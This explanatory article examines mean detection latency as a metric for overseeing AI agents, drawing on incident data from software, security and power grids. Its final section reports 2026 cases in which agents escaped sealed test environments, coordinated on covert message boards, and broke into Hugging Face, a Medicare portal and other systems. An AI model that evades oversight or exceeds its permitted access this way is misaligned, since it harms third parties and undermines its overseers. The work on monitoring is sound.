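# Why mean detection latency can mislead as a safety metric for AI agent oversight

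## What detection latency is and why overseers average it

Detection latency is the time between an AI agent's first unauthorised or harmful action and the moment its overseers find out. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or calling software tools. A company might leave one to repair a broken data pipeline overnight. Because an agent acts directly on files, accounts and machines, its errors can do damage before anyone checks its work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* starts from this risk and lists moving money, deleting data and sending messages among its examples of irreversible actions.

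Overseers rely on monitors, which are programs, models or people that watch an agent's actions and raise alerts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers of AI systems run automated monitors in layers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones go over the flagged interactions afterwards, and periodic reviews of pooled logs cover failures that the fast layer cannot catch. People also report problems that automated monitors miss. The paper cites a study of incidents at generative AI cloud services (software failures, not misbehaving agents) in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. Detection time therefore depends a good deal on which layer or person catches the problem.

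### The stages of an incident

Suppose that at 02:00 the pipeline agent opens a file of passwords it has no permission to use and starts copying customer records to an outside server. The onset is the moment of the agent's first unauthorised or harmful action, here 02:00. At 02:06 a network log records an unusual transfer. This is the first signal, a trace that somebody could notice, though nobody has yet. At 02:40 a monitor processing the log in batches raises an alert, and the incident is detected.

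The engineer on call opens the alert at 08:10, mistakes it for a scheduled backup, and realizes what has happened only at 08:30. This later time marks recognition, when people able to act understand what an alert means. At 08:50 the engineer cancels the passwords and shuts the agent down. This is containment, when the harmful activity stops. The pipeline works again at 14:00, and by 18:00 the team has also closed the gap in permissions that the agent exploited, which completes the resolution. Disclosure occurs when the company informs a regulator or the public, and it has separate legal deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for serious incidents under the EU AI Act as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger.

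Detection latency in this incident is 40 minutes. Mean time to detect, or MTTD, is the average of such latencies over a set of *n* incidents:

$$\text{MTTD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_{\text{detection},i} - t_{\text{onset},i}\right)$$

Its companion, MTTR, is less settled. It most naturally stands for mean time to resolve, but Atlassian's *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide from a software company, gives four readings of the R, and adds a separate mean time to acknowledge an alert. On the invented incident they come out like this:

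| Average | Clock starts | Clock stops | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Onset | Alert | 40 min |
| Time to acknowledge | Alert | Someone starts work on it | 5 h 30 min |
| Time to repair | Repair work begins (08:50) | System works again | 5 h 10 min |
| Time to respond | Alert | System works again | 11 h 20 min |
| Time to recover | Onset | System works again | 12 h |
| Time to resolve | Onset | System works and the team has guarded against a repeat | 16 h |

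Atlassian adds that teams most often count MTTR in business hours. If the working day starts at 08:00, the 16 hours in the last row become 10, because the count leaves out the hours the agent ran overnight.

No interval in the table ends at containment. The agent was free to do harm for 6 hours and 50 minutes, and MTTD covers only the first 40 minutes. Another 5 hours and 50 minutes passed between detection and recognition, a period that standard incident records hardly capture. The Center for Internet Security's *The CIS Security Metrics* (2009) requires dates of occurrence, discovery, containment and recovery for every security incident, but makes the date of verification, the closest equivalent to recognition, optional. The report template that Sidhu and colleagues propose for AI incidents has fields for the start, detection and end.

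The starting point for measuring latency also varies. In software operations, O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* starts the clock when customers could first see the impact, so an agent quietly copying records might never start it. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling incidents in AI agents, measures a "check time" that begins when an agent's action triggers a rule, which excludes anything the agent did before then. Security teams often cannot date the onset exactly, and the Center for Internet Security tells them to enter the latest date by which the incident must have begun. If the true onset was earlier, the recorded latency is too short.

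### What an average does with ten incidents

Take ten incidents. Monitors find nine of them after 10 minutes each, and the tenth after 10 days.

The mean is the sum of the latencies divided by their number. Ten days is 14,400 minutes, so the sum is 14,490 minutes and the mean is 1,449 minutes, or about 24 hours, although no incident in the set took close to that long to find. The median, the middle value when the latencies are sorted, is 10 minutes. The median is also the 50th percentile, where a percentile is the value below which a given share of cases falls. Because the set is so small, the higher percentiles jump from 10 minutes at the 80th to 10 days at the 95th, counted in the simplest way.

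Multiplying the mean by the number of incidents gives the total time during which agents misbehaved undetected, here about 241 hours. The median can't be used to recover this total, and an overseer who saw only the median of 10 minutes would not know that one agent had misbehaved undetected for 10 days. If harm builds up at a steady rate until someone notices, the total undetected time is what the overseer should want to reduce, and the mean tracks it.

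Means can also be added. The mean time from onset to detection plus the mean time from detection to containment equals the mean time from onset to containment, if all three cover the same incidents. Medians do not generally add this way. Two departments can also work out a joint mean from their own means and incident counts without exchanging any records, which they could not do with medians. Both properties help people decide where in the response to spend money.

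Overseers also use the average because people already know it. A board that has read MTTD figures for its network security can understand one for its AI agents without learning new statistics. It is also easy to see why a low value is desirable. The Center for Internet Security reasons that the faster an organisation detects an incident, the less damage it is likely to suffer. O'Reilly calls time to detect the most important metric for incidents that people must fix by hand, since they can't start repairing a problem until someone notices it.

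### From broken parts to security alerts

The habit of averaging comes from equipment repair. The US military's *MIL-HDBK-472* (1966) covers how to predict how easily technicians can maintain equipment, and US Army Materiel Command's *Maintainability Engineering Theory and Practice* (1976) sets out the arithmetic, which can be done with a slide rule. An engineer lists the replaceable parts, estimates how often each one fails and how long it takes to replace, and averages the repair times, weighted by failure rate. Once the equipment is in use, the measured mean time to repair (MTTR) is total repair time divided by the number of repairs.

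For some equipment this single number was all that anyone needed. The handbook's simplest case is the exponential distribution, in which a repair that has already gone on for an hour is no more and no less likely to finish in the next minute than one that has just begun. The probability of finishing within time *t* is then

$$M(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\text{MTTR}}$$

and the mean fixes everything else. Half of all repairs finish within about 0.7 times the mean, 90% within 2.3 times and 95% within 3 times. A buyer who specifies the mean has specified the slow repairs as well.

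The formula fits the ten incidents badly. For a mean of 24 hours, it gives a median of about 17 hours, but the actual median is 10 minutes. It predicts that overseers would find fewer than one incident in a hundred within 10 minutes, but they found nine in ten. It also predicts a latency above 10 days only about once in 20,000 incidents.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are far more common than in an exponential distribution. The ten incidents are invented, so they cannot establish that detection times generally have this shape, but they show what goes wrong if they do. The mean no longer determines the rest of the distribution, so a reader who sees "24 hours" cannot tell whether every incident took about a day or one took ten days.

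The engineers knew this. According to the Army handbook, outside the exponential case, MTTR by itself "does not tell us enough about the tails of the distribution", meaning how often very long repairs occur and how long they last. Buyers could therefore set a maximum repair time, usually at the 90th or 95th percentile, alongside the mean, and *MIL-STD-471A* (1973) already included a test for a combined requirement of mean and percentile.

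Much of that caution was lost as the measure spread to software. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on keeping large online services running, Davidovič writes that engineers often measure mean time to recovery (MTTR) and sometimes use it to judge improvements or follow trends, though Davidovič considers it poorly suited to both uses. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck report that management teams often use MTTR to judge whether a reliability programme has worked. Courtney Nash, who studies software incidents, objects in Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* that a worn part fails in much the same way each time, whereas every failure of a complex software system is different. Some companies now use a pairing similar to the Army's. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for the mean time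 to mitigation and a second target that teams mitigate more than 80% of the most severe incidents within 30 minutes.

Security teams adopted the detection half. In 2009, a group of 100 industry experts agreed on the Center for Internet Security's metrics, which include a "mean time to incident discovery" with the same formula as MTTD. The experts could not agree on a good value because they had too little field data, though a breach report from the year before suggested a range of weeks to months. They also noted that a mean may represent detection times poorly when the times fall into two or more clusters, as they do in the ten incidents above.

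### The same averages for AI agents

Proposals to use these averages for AI have multiplied since 2025. Sidhu and colleagues ask organisations that run AI systems to design their monitoring to minimise MTTD, set MTTD targets in proportion to risk, and have rules for escalating missed targets, for example to an outside audit. They concede that some harms have no clear onset and may have higher MTTDs. At least one consultancy already offers clients a dashboard for agent operations built around MTTD and MTTR (Digital Applied, *AI Incident Metrics*, 2026).

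Researchers who test monitors have also adopted the convention. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 9,429 staged runs of coding agents and marked the step at which each rogue run first departs from its authorised task. One of their measures is the mean number of steps from that point to the monitor's alert, counting only runs in which the monitor raised one. They say this measure follows the mean-time-to-detection convention of intrusion detection. Steps suit agents because an agent may take 12 steps in a minute or in an hour. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) compares methods in seconds and reports that its own cuts anomaly-detection latency from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds.

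*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) applies average repair time to groups of AI agents that work together, and tests the metric on 200 simulated runs. As with the older metric, it is unclear when timing starts. The formula starts timing when the system detects a fault, but the breakdown of the same interval includes detection time as its first component. The paper also recommends reporting a median, because an occasional long wait for human approval raises the average.

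That remedy can hide the slowest detections. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of outages and faults in services that run AI models, reports detection, diagnosis and mitigation times at the 50th and 75th percentiles, on the grounds that these are more useful in daily operations than extreme outliers. That is a sensible choice for engineers comparing one month with the next, and the 75th percentile did show mitigation time rising from about 32 hours in April 2025 to about 49 in May. Overseers of AI agents have more reason to care about the outliers. In the set of ten incidents, the 75th percentile is 10 minutes, and it would still be 10 minutes if the last agent had gone unnoticed for a year.

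The mean would rise to more than 36 days. An overseer would then know that something had gone badly wrong, but not whether it had happened once or many times. So when a developer reports that it detects misbehaving agents in 24 hours on average, what can and can't an overseer learn from that number?

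## How long incidents last in software, security and infrastructure records

The answer depends on whether real latencies look more like an exponential distribution or more like the ten invented incidents. Too few AI agent incidents are on record to tell, so the evidence has to come from software operations, network security and electricity supply, which have kept records for longer. None of these records concern misbehaving agents, and most measure the time until an incident was resolved, not just the time until someone noticed it.

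### Software outages

The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, grew out of Courtney Nash's research for the software company Verica into failures in two widely used infrastructure tools, Kubernetes and Kafka. Nash kept collecting reports and soon had other people sending them in, as Nash recounts in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. Everything in the collection was already public, including full post-mortems, status pages, news articles, conference talks and tweets. In 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, going back to 2008, according to ITOps Times. A year later it held nearly 10,000, and Cyentia Institute's *The 2022 VOID Report* (2022) still puts the number of organisations at close to 600. Almost all the growth therefore came from collecting more reports per organisation, about 17 each instead of three.

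VOID's staff take each incident's duration from the report or calculate it from times given there. In the 2021 edition, more than half of the incidents ended within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell. The rest form a long tail on the right of the histogram. Nash says every company's data have this shape.

The data in Davidovič's Google study have a similar shape. They cover 798 incidents at Company A, 350 at Company B and 2,186 at Company C. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) reproduces the histograms, each drawn once over a short time span and once over a longer one to show the tail. An average for Company B in 2019 would be based on only 103 incidents. Davidovič's doubts about such averages are based partly on simulations.

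Data from a single company show more clearly how long the tail can be. The blog post *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) examines the status page of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where the four longest incidents lasted 223, 58, 57 and 22 days. All four were billing problems, so the post leaves billing out of its analysis. This makes sense for studying outages, but that single exclusion removes the far end of the tail.

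*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025), the most careful of the cloud studies, reports the median and 95th percentile of failure duration for each service, so the tail is visible separately. It covers web, cloud and gaming services, using data from operators' status pages, sites where users report outages, and counts of online players. It avoids the 99th percentile because each service has at most a few hundred recorded failures, so that figure would reflect only the worst couple.

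They also compared these durations with an archive of older failures. The median had not improved in 20 years, and on operators' own reports for web services it was about five times longer. The 95th percentile, on the other hand, was 4 to 10 times shorter. Someone who followed only the median would have missed most of the progress. (The older archive consists largely of hardware and workstation failures, so some of the change may come from what people were counting.)

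### Duration and severity

In 2022 VOID added a field for severity, and its staff found no link between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. VOID describes companies with long and short incidents at nearly every level of seriousness, from very minor to "existentially critical". According to Silicon UK's *Verica announces the second annual Verica Open Incident Database VOID report*, Nash had heard some people predict beforehand that longer incidents would be worse. Others expected companies to put everyone on the worst incidents and finish them sooner.

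Severity could affect how long incidents last in opposing ways that cancel out in a correlation. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers faults in the services that run AI models and not misbehaving agents, found that high-severity incidents took longer to mitigate than medium-severity ones. But low-severity incidents took longest of all, because engineers often left them open. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it can be close to zero for a U-shaped pattern like this one even though severity affects duration.

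The result also depends on how severity is measured. Talluri and colleagues found no correlation in web operators' reports, but a mild correlation of about 0.3 when they measured severity by the number of user complaints or the drop in players. They suspect the operators' ratings hide the link, because operators label most failures as minor.

VOID found no link between an incident's severity and its time to resolve, but this leaves open whether an AI agent does more damage the longer it goes undetected. Repair takes up much of a typical outage, and during a repair people know about the problem and can decide how urgently to treat it. They can't do that before anyone has noticed the incident.

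### How long intruders go unnoticed

Network intrusions are a closer parallel to an agent copying customer records, because nothing visibly breaks in either case. Security companies call the time from break-in to discovery "dwell time", and it is the closest regularly published measure to detection latency.

Two annual reports differ by a factor of 13 on how long breaches go undetected. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. IBM's 2026 report gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Both companies sell security services, so both stand to gain when readers worry about slow detection.

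Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a median with a mean, but the two companies also study different incidents. Mandiant's figure comes from cases that its own consultants worked on, while IBM's comes from a survey of 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). The ratio of 13 is therefore not reliable evidence about the shape of either distribution.

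The mean and spread of discovery times show the shape of the distribution only if they come from the same set of incidents. *When to Invest in Security* (2017) reports both for 150 entries with exact discovery times in VCDB, a public database of security breaches. The mean was about 198 days, and times ranged from 10 hours to six years. Defenders discovered about 23% of the attacks within 20 days and about 72% within the mean time.

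An exponential distribution with the same mean would put 10% of discoveries within 20 days and 63% within the mean. In a set of 150 incidents, it would give about a 1 in 400 chance of including one that lasted six years. VCDB therefore has more quick discoveries than an exponential distribution would produce, and at least one that is far slower than expected. This is a rough check, not a formal test, and the evidence at the slow end is a single case. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) found no earlier statistical model of the time it takes to identify a breach.

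Mandiant's 14-day median also covers attacks with very different dwell times. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Break-ins using the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware averaged 393 days. At the other extreme, attackers told the victim about the break-in in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases, usually because they wanted money. In those cases, dwell time measures how long the attacker chose to wait, not how well anyone was monitoring. A misbehaving AI agent would rarely have a reason to reveal itself, so the 14-day median may underestimate how long companies would take to catch one.

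The mix of attacks can move the median even if defenders don't change. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026) attributes the rise to attackers getting better at evading defences. The report itself cites the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which take longer to detect. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant tracked. Detection improved on another measure in the same year even as the median got worse, with the share of victims who found the first evidence themselves rising from 43% to 52%.

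### Skewed, heavy-tailed, or a power law

People who criticise averages of incident times often conflate three claims, each stronger than the last: that durations are skewed, that they are heavy-tailed, and that they follow a power law. All the records above support skew, the power-grid records firmly support heavy tails, and none establishes a power law.

Incident durations are right-skewed when most are short and a few are long, which usually pulls the mean above the median. A histogram or a comparison of the mean with the median is enough to show this. But skew alone does little to make a mean misleading. The exponential distribution is also skewed, and its mean determines the whole distribution. Nash therefore goes too far in arguing that the shape of VOID's histograms "alone means that you can't take the mean". That conclusion may well be right for software outages, but it needs evidence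 about the tail, which a histogram shows poorly because so few incidents fall there.

Put exactly, the duration *T* of an incident is heavy-tailed if, for every rate λ > 0, however small,

$$e^{\lambda t}\,P(T>t)\to\infty \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

which means that the chance of lasting longer than *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. No finite set of incidents can prove a statement about infinity. In practice, analysts fit an exponential to the data and test whether it fails, and in which direction. They can also plot the share of incidents still unresolved after each length of time, with that share on a logarithmic scale. Exponential durations then fall along a straight line, while heavy-tailed ones bend away above it.

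Electricity companies have good data on how long incidents last, because they log every line failure to the minute. *Heavy-tailed Transmission Line Restoration Times Observed in Utility Data* (Kancherla and Dobson, 2018) covers 5,594 unplanned outages of high-voltage lines at one American utility over 14 years, excluding those that cleared in under a minute. The exponential distribution didn't fit the restoration times at all. The mean was 907 minutes, about 15 hours, and even with 14 years of data its 95% confidence interval ran from 191 to 1,625 minutes.

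They also describe the tail by a line's chance of coming back in the next minute. Among the long outages, this chance is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is how long the line has already been out. A line that has been down for ten days is a tenth as likely to return in the next minute as one that has been down for a day. If outage times were exponentially distributed, the two lines would be equally likely to return.

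The lognormal distribution came closer to these data, though the real tail was slightly heavier still. Durations are lognormal when their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve, whose standard deviation σ then controls how far the long cases stretch. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fits a lognormal to line restoration times and gets σ = 2.43. For any lognormal, the mean divided by the median is

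$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

and with σ = 2.43 that comes to about 19. Roughly 89% of outages would end sooner than the average one.

The distribution of restoration times is less clear for storms and other large events. In *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system*, Dobson and Ekisheva (2022) separately tested 352 events across North America, each with at least ten outages. Restoration times were consistent with a lognormal distribution in about 60% of the events and with an exponential distribution in about a third. Both shares are probably too high, since half of the events had 13 outages or fewer and a test on so few numbers seldom rejects a distribution. The gap between the mean and median duration is clearer, at 379 hours versus 73 for events in the eastern part of the continent.

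The third claim is that durations follow a power law, at least beyond some point:

$$P(T>t) = C\,t^{-a}$$

Here *C* is a constant, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly long incidents become rare. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −*a*. Many other distributions also look straight over part of their range, so a straight-looking plot is weak evidence of a power law. Writers on software sometimes assume a power law without testing for one. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), for instance, uses power-law repair times as an illustration and doesn't fit them to any records.

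Clauset, Shalizi and Newman worked out a proper test of whether durations follow a power law. The analyst first finds the duration above which a power law fits best and estimates the exponent from the incidents beyond it. The analyst then uses a goodness-of-fit test to check whether a true power law would plausibly produce data like these. Even if it would, another distribution might fit equally well, so the analyst also checks whether the observed durations are more probable under the power law or under alternatives such as the lognormal.

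Rosas-Casals and Solé (2009), in *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid*, ran this test on 897 restoration times from 2002 to 2008. A power law was plausible only for the 157 times above about 150 minutes. The exponential failed decisively. The comparison with the lognormal gave *p* = 0.70, which is inconclusive by their own threshold of 0.1, although they write that the lognormal can be ruled out too. A power law with a cutoff, which makes the very longest durations rarer, fit slightly better than a plain one.

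The table below shows why the lognormal and the power law are so hard to tell apart. It gives the chance, under each distribution, that an outage lasts many times longer than the median. I used σ = 2.43 for the lognormal and *a* = 0.84 for the power law, the slope that Kancherla and Dobson measured in the tail of their data. For simplicity, the power law is assumed to hold from the median upwards.

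| Longer than | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × median | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 14 |
| 100 × median | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 34 | 1 in 96 |
| 1,000 × median | Practically never | 1 in 450 | 1 in 660 |
| 10,000 × median | Practically never | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 4,600 |

A few dozen incidents can be enough to reject the exponential distribution. Choosing between the lognormal and the power law is harder, because the power law only overtakes the lognormal somewhere beyond 1,000 times the median duration, and even a record of several hundred incidents may include none that long. An AI developer with 50 incidents could not expect to distinguish the two.

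The choice between a lognormal and a power law does matter for the mean. A lognormal always has a finite mean, but a power law has one only if *a* is greater than 1. This is because the mean is the area under the curve of *P*(*T* > *t*), which is infinite if the curve falls as slowly as 1/*t* or more slowly. Kancherla and Dobson say that their tail, extended indefinitely, would have a large but finite mean, but with *a* = 0.84 the mean would be infinite. It would also be infinite for the European data, where *a* is about 0.69 on the same scale. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) reports slopes between 1.6 and 1.9 at four American utilities that deliver power to homes and businesses, which would give a finite mean. No real outage lasts forever, so any actual list of outages has a finite mean. An infinite mean in the model is a sign that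 the average may never settle as more incidents come in.

In security, the clearest claim of a power law is about cost rather than time. *An Empirical Analysis of Cyber Security Incidents at a Large Organization* reports that the costs of about 60,000 security events over six years had a power-law tail, which became less extreme over time. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) reports that the largest 100 of 60,767 events at one organisation took up a quarter of all staff response hours. This figure measures response work rather than time undetected, but it shows that a tiny share of incidents can make up a large part of a total.

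### How far to trust the records

Companies choose which incidents to publish, and their choices differ from what their customers notice. Talluri and colleagues compared GitHub's status page with user complaints and found that four of the five major failures appeared in both, but many of the minor failures GitHub reported had no matching complaints. VOID contains only public reports, so it leaves out the outages that companies kept to themselves, and nobody knows whether those were shorter or longer than the published ones. In VCDB, fewer than half of the 325 entries that gave any discovery time gave an exact one.

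The start and end of an incident are often uncertain too. Nash calls durations "fuzzy on both ends" and mentions that they can even be negative. When GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, its engineers started investigating at 04:06 UTC, which was late evening in the United States and early morning in Europe. Users reported the failure only once they had woken up and tried to work. A duration measured from their complaints would start hours later than one measured from the engineers' investigation.

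The rule for finding when an incident starts and ends sometimes determines the result. Cetin (2023), in *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, found that failures reported by users lasted longer than those reported by providers. Talluri and colleagues, including Cetin, later found the opposite using data on the same three cloud providers over the same years. Cetin counted a failure as under way whenever complaints exceeded the 75th percentile for a page of data covering just under 24 hours. Only about a quarter of the readings can lie above that threshold, so the rule marks up to six hours of every page as failure, whether the real problem lasted twenty minutes or all day. The later study looked for sudden jumps in complaints instead.

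The longest durations affect the mean most, and they are also the most suspect. The longest restoration in the European grid data took 44,640 minutes, exactly 31 days. The association that collected the data published them month by month, so this may only be the point at which counting stopped. Security records have a similar problem at the start of an incident. Mandiant points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so after a break-in lasting 393 days they can no longer see how the attacker got in. If investigators date the onset from the oldest surviving trace, the recorded dwell time will be too short, especially for the slowest detections.

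Finally, all these collections mix different kinds of incident, and mixing can create a heavy tail by itself. Ahmad and Dobson attribute the tail in their data to mixing small power failures, which usually need one repair crew, with large ones, which need many crews and take much longer to fix. A developer that pooled trivial rule violations with serious break-ins by its agents could get a long tail of detection times for the same reason. Separating the incidents by type would probably shorten the tail but not remove it, since even among power failures with the same number of outages, some took hundreds of times longer to fix than others.

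## How long disclosed AI agent incidents went undetected

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers published accounts of agents that had got into systems they had no permission to use. Some accounts give enough dates to estimate how long the agents went unnoticed. The most detailed concerns OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline that is often exact to the minute, and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

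### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident by its dates

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in an internal store of software packages asking for the file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, but they all had access to the store. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and getting internet access it should not have had.

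On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test run. The agents continued until their traffic crashed the store late on 4 July, which led to a second alert the next day. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

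By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without yet knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A third alert reached OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July its investigators connected the company's own agents with the break-in.

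Detection latency needs one start and one end. This incident offers at least five of each, and the table gives the number of days between them:

| Clock starts | 26 May: team notices | 27 June: first alert | 5 July: second alert | 19 July: third alert | 20 July: link to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: first file an agent is known to have written to the store | 36 | 68 | 76 | 90 | 91 |
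| 8 May: first reported attempt to get around the internet block | 18 | 50 | 58 | 72 | 73 |
| 12 May: first message | 14 | 46 | 54 | 68 | 69 |
| 8 July: agents back on the internet | – | – | – | 11 | 12 |
| 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's systems | – | – | – | 8 | 9 |

If onset is the first unauthorised or harmful action, the best candidate is 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to break through the store to reach the internet. OpenAI's shorter timeline begins with the message of 12 May, although the agents on the early board used credentials that OpenAI had given them and did not need to exploit any flaw. OpenAI says the events relevant to the break-in itself began on 8 July.

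The end of the interval is harder to determine. The team that noticed something in late May had detected the message board, in the sense that people at OpenAI then knew about it. But OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance were still not apparent to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. The team detected the board 14 days after the first message, and another 55 days passed before anyone understood that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. An MTTD that used the May date would omit those 55 days.

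It is also unclear how many incidents there were. The May agents were in training runs and the July agents were in tests, and OpenAI had rebuilt the store in between. One could reasonably count one incident of 54 days (12 May to 5 July) and another of 11 days (8 to 19 July). Their mean is 32.5 days, less than half the 68 days of a single incident lasting from May to the third alert. Counting by agent would give another result. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, puts the number of agents on the July board at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many of them started only on 10 or 11 July, so their latencies would be closer to 8 or 9 days.

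Agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the activity at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face while investigating. Without this second attack, the 11-day delay would have been longer, though probably not by much, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the address of OpenAI's package store.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The alert came on a Sunday, so a team that counts only business hours would record the delay as zero. The two earlier alerts also came on a weekend.

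METR's review supports part of this chronology. It dates the main July message board to the evening of 8 July and mentions another that appeared about five hours earlier, which is consistent with the first message at 16:01 UTC in OpenAI's timeline. But the review focused on 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation and the incidents during training, so OpenAI's account is the only source for its detection dates.

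### Other disclosed cases

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, halted its hacking tests and began searching past ones for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the following day the company had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

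The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone undetected for between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic later realised that it had missed a set of transcripts, and in August it found a January incident in them, the fourth overall. That incident had gone undetected for six to eight months, the longest of any case here. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

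The runs in these four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The agents had finished long before anyone looked, and no monitoring was bringing detection closer in the meantime, so these latencies mostly reflect when Anthropic decided to search. In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, presumably without any sign that an AI agent had written it. Anthropic did not learn what its agent had done until much later.

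The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the quickest detection by people running a test. It gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations, 19 in all, between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. On the morning of 28 July, an automated alert flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and terminated every run within an hour of the alert.

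Three days is an upper limit, because AISI does not give the hour of the first unsanctioned action. An outsider may have noticed sooner. The agent edited its earlier posts after someone publicly challenged its code, so the challenge must have come while the agent was still running.

Two of the 19 actions involved an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI did not tell the company about them until 3 August. The same event therefore has a latency of up to three days for the tester and up to nine for the developer. OpenAI had heard on 29 July about a separate case at Irregular, which also built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents. The latency of that case is unknown because OpenAI gives no start date.

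Even less is known about the German wiki incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board for tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. The site's moderators began deleting pages in June, and one agent then posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity.

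The start date is more certain in the Australian case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and test runs because of the Hugging Face incident, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles reports from the Guardian and TechCrunch and OpenAI's statement.

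| Case | Onset | Who found it, and how | When | Latency | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Not published | Moderators, on their own site; OpenAI has not said how it found out | Moderators by June; OpenAI unknown | Unknown | Press reports, by early September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by searching past runs | 24 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 27 July |
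| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in transcripts its first search missed | August | 6 to 8 months | Not published |
| AISI | 25 July at the earliest | AISI, from an automated alert | 28 July | Up to 3 days | OpenAI on 3 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by reviewing past runs | Mid-August | About 58 days | 10 September |

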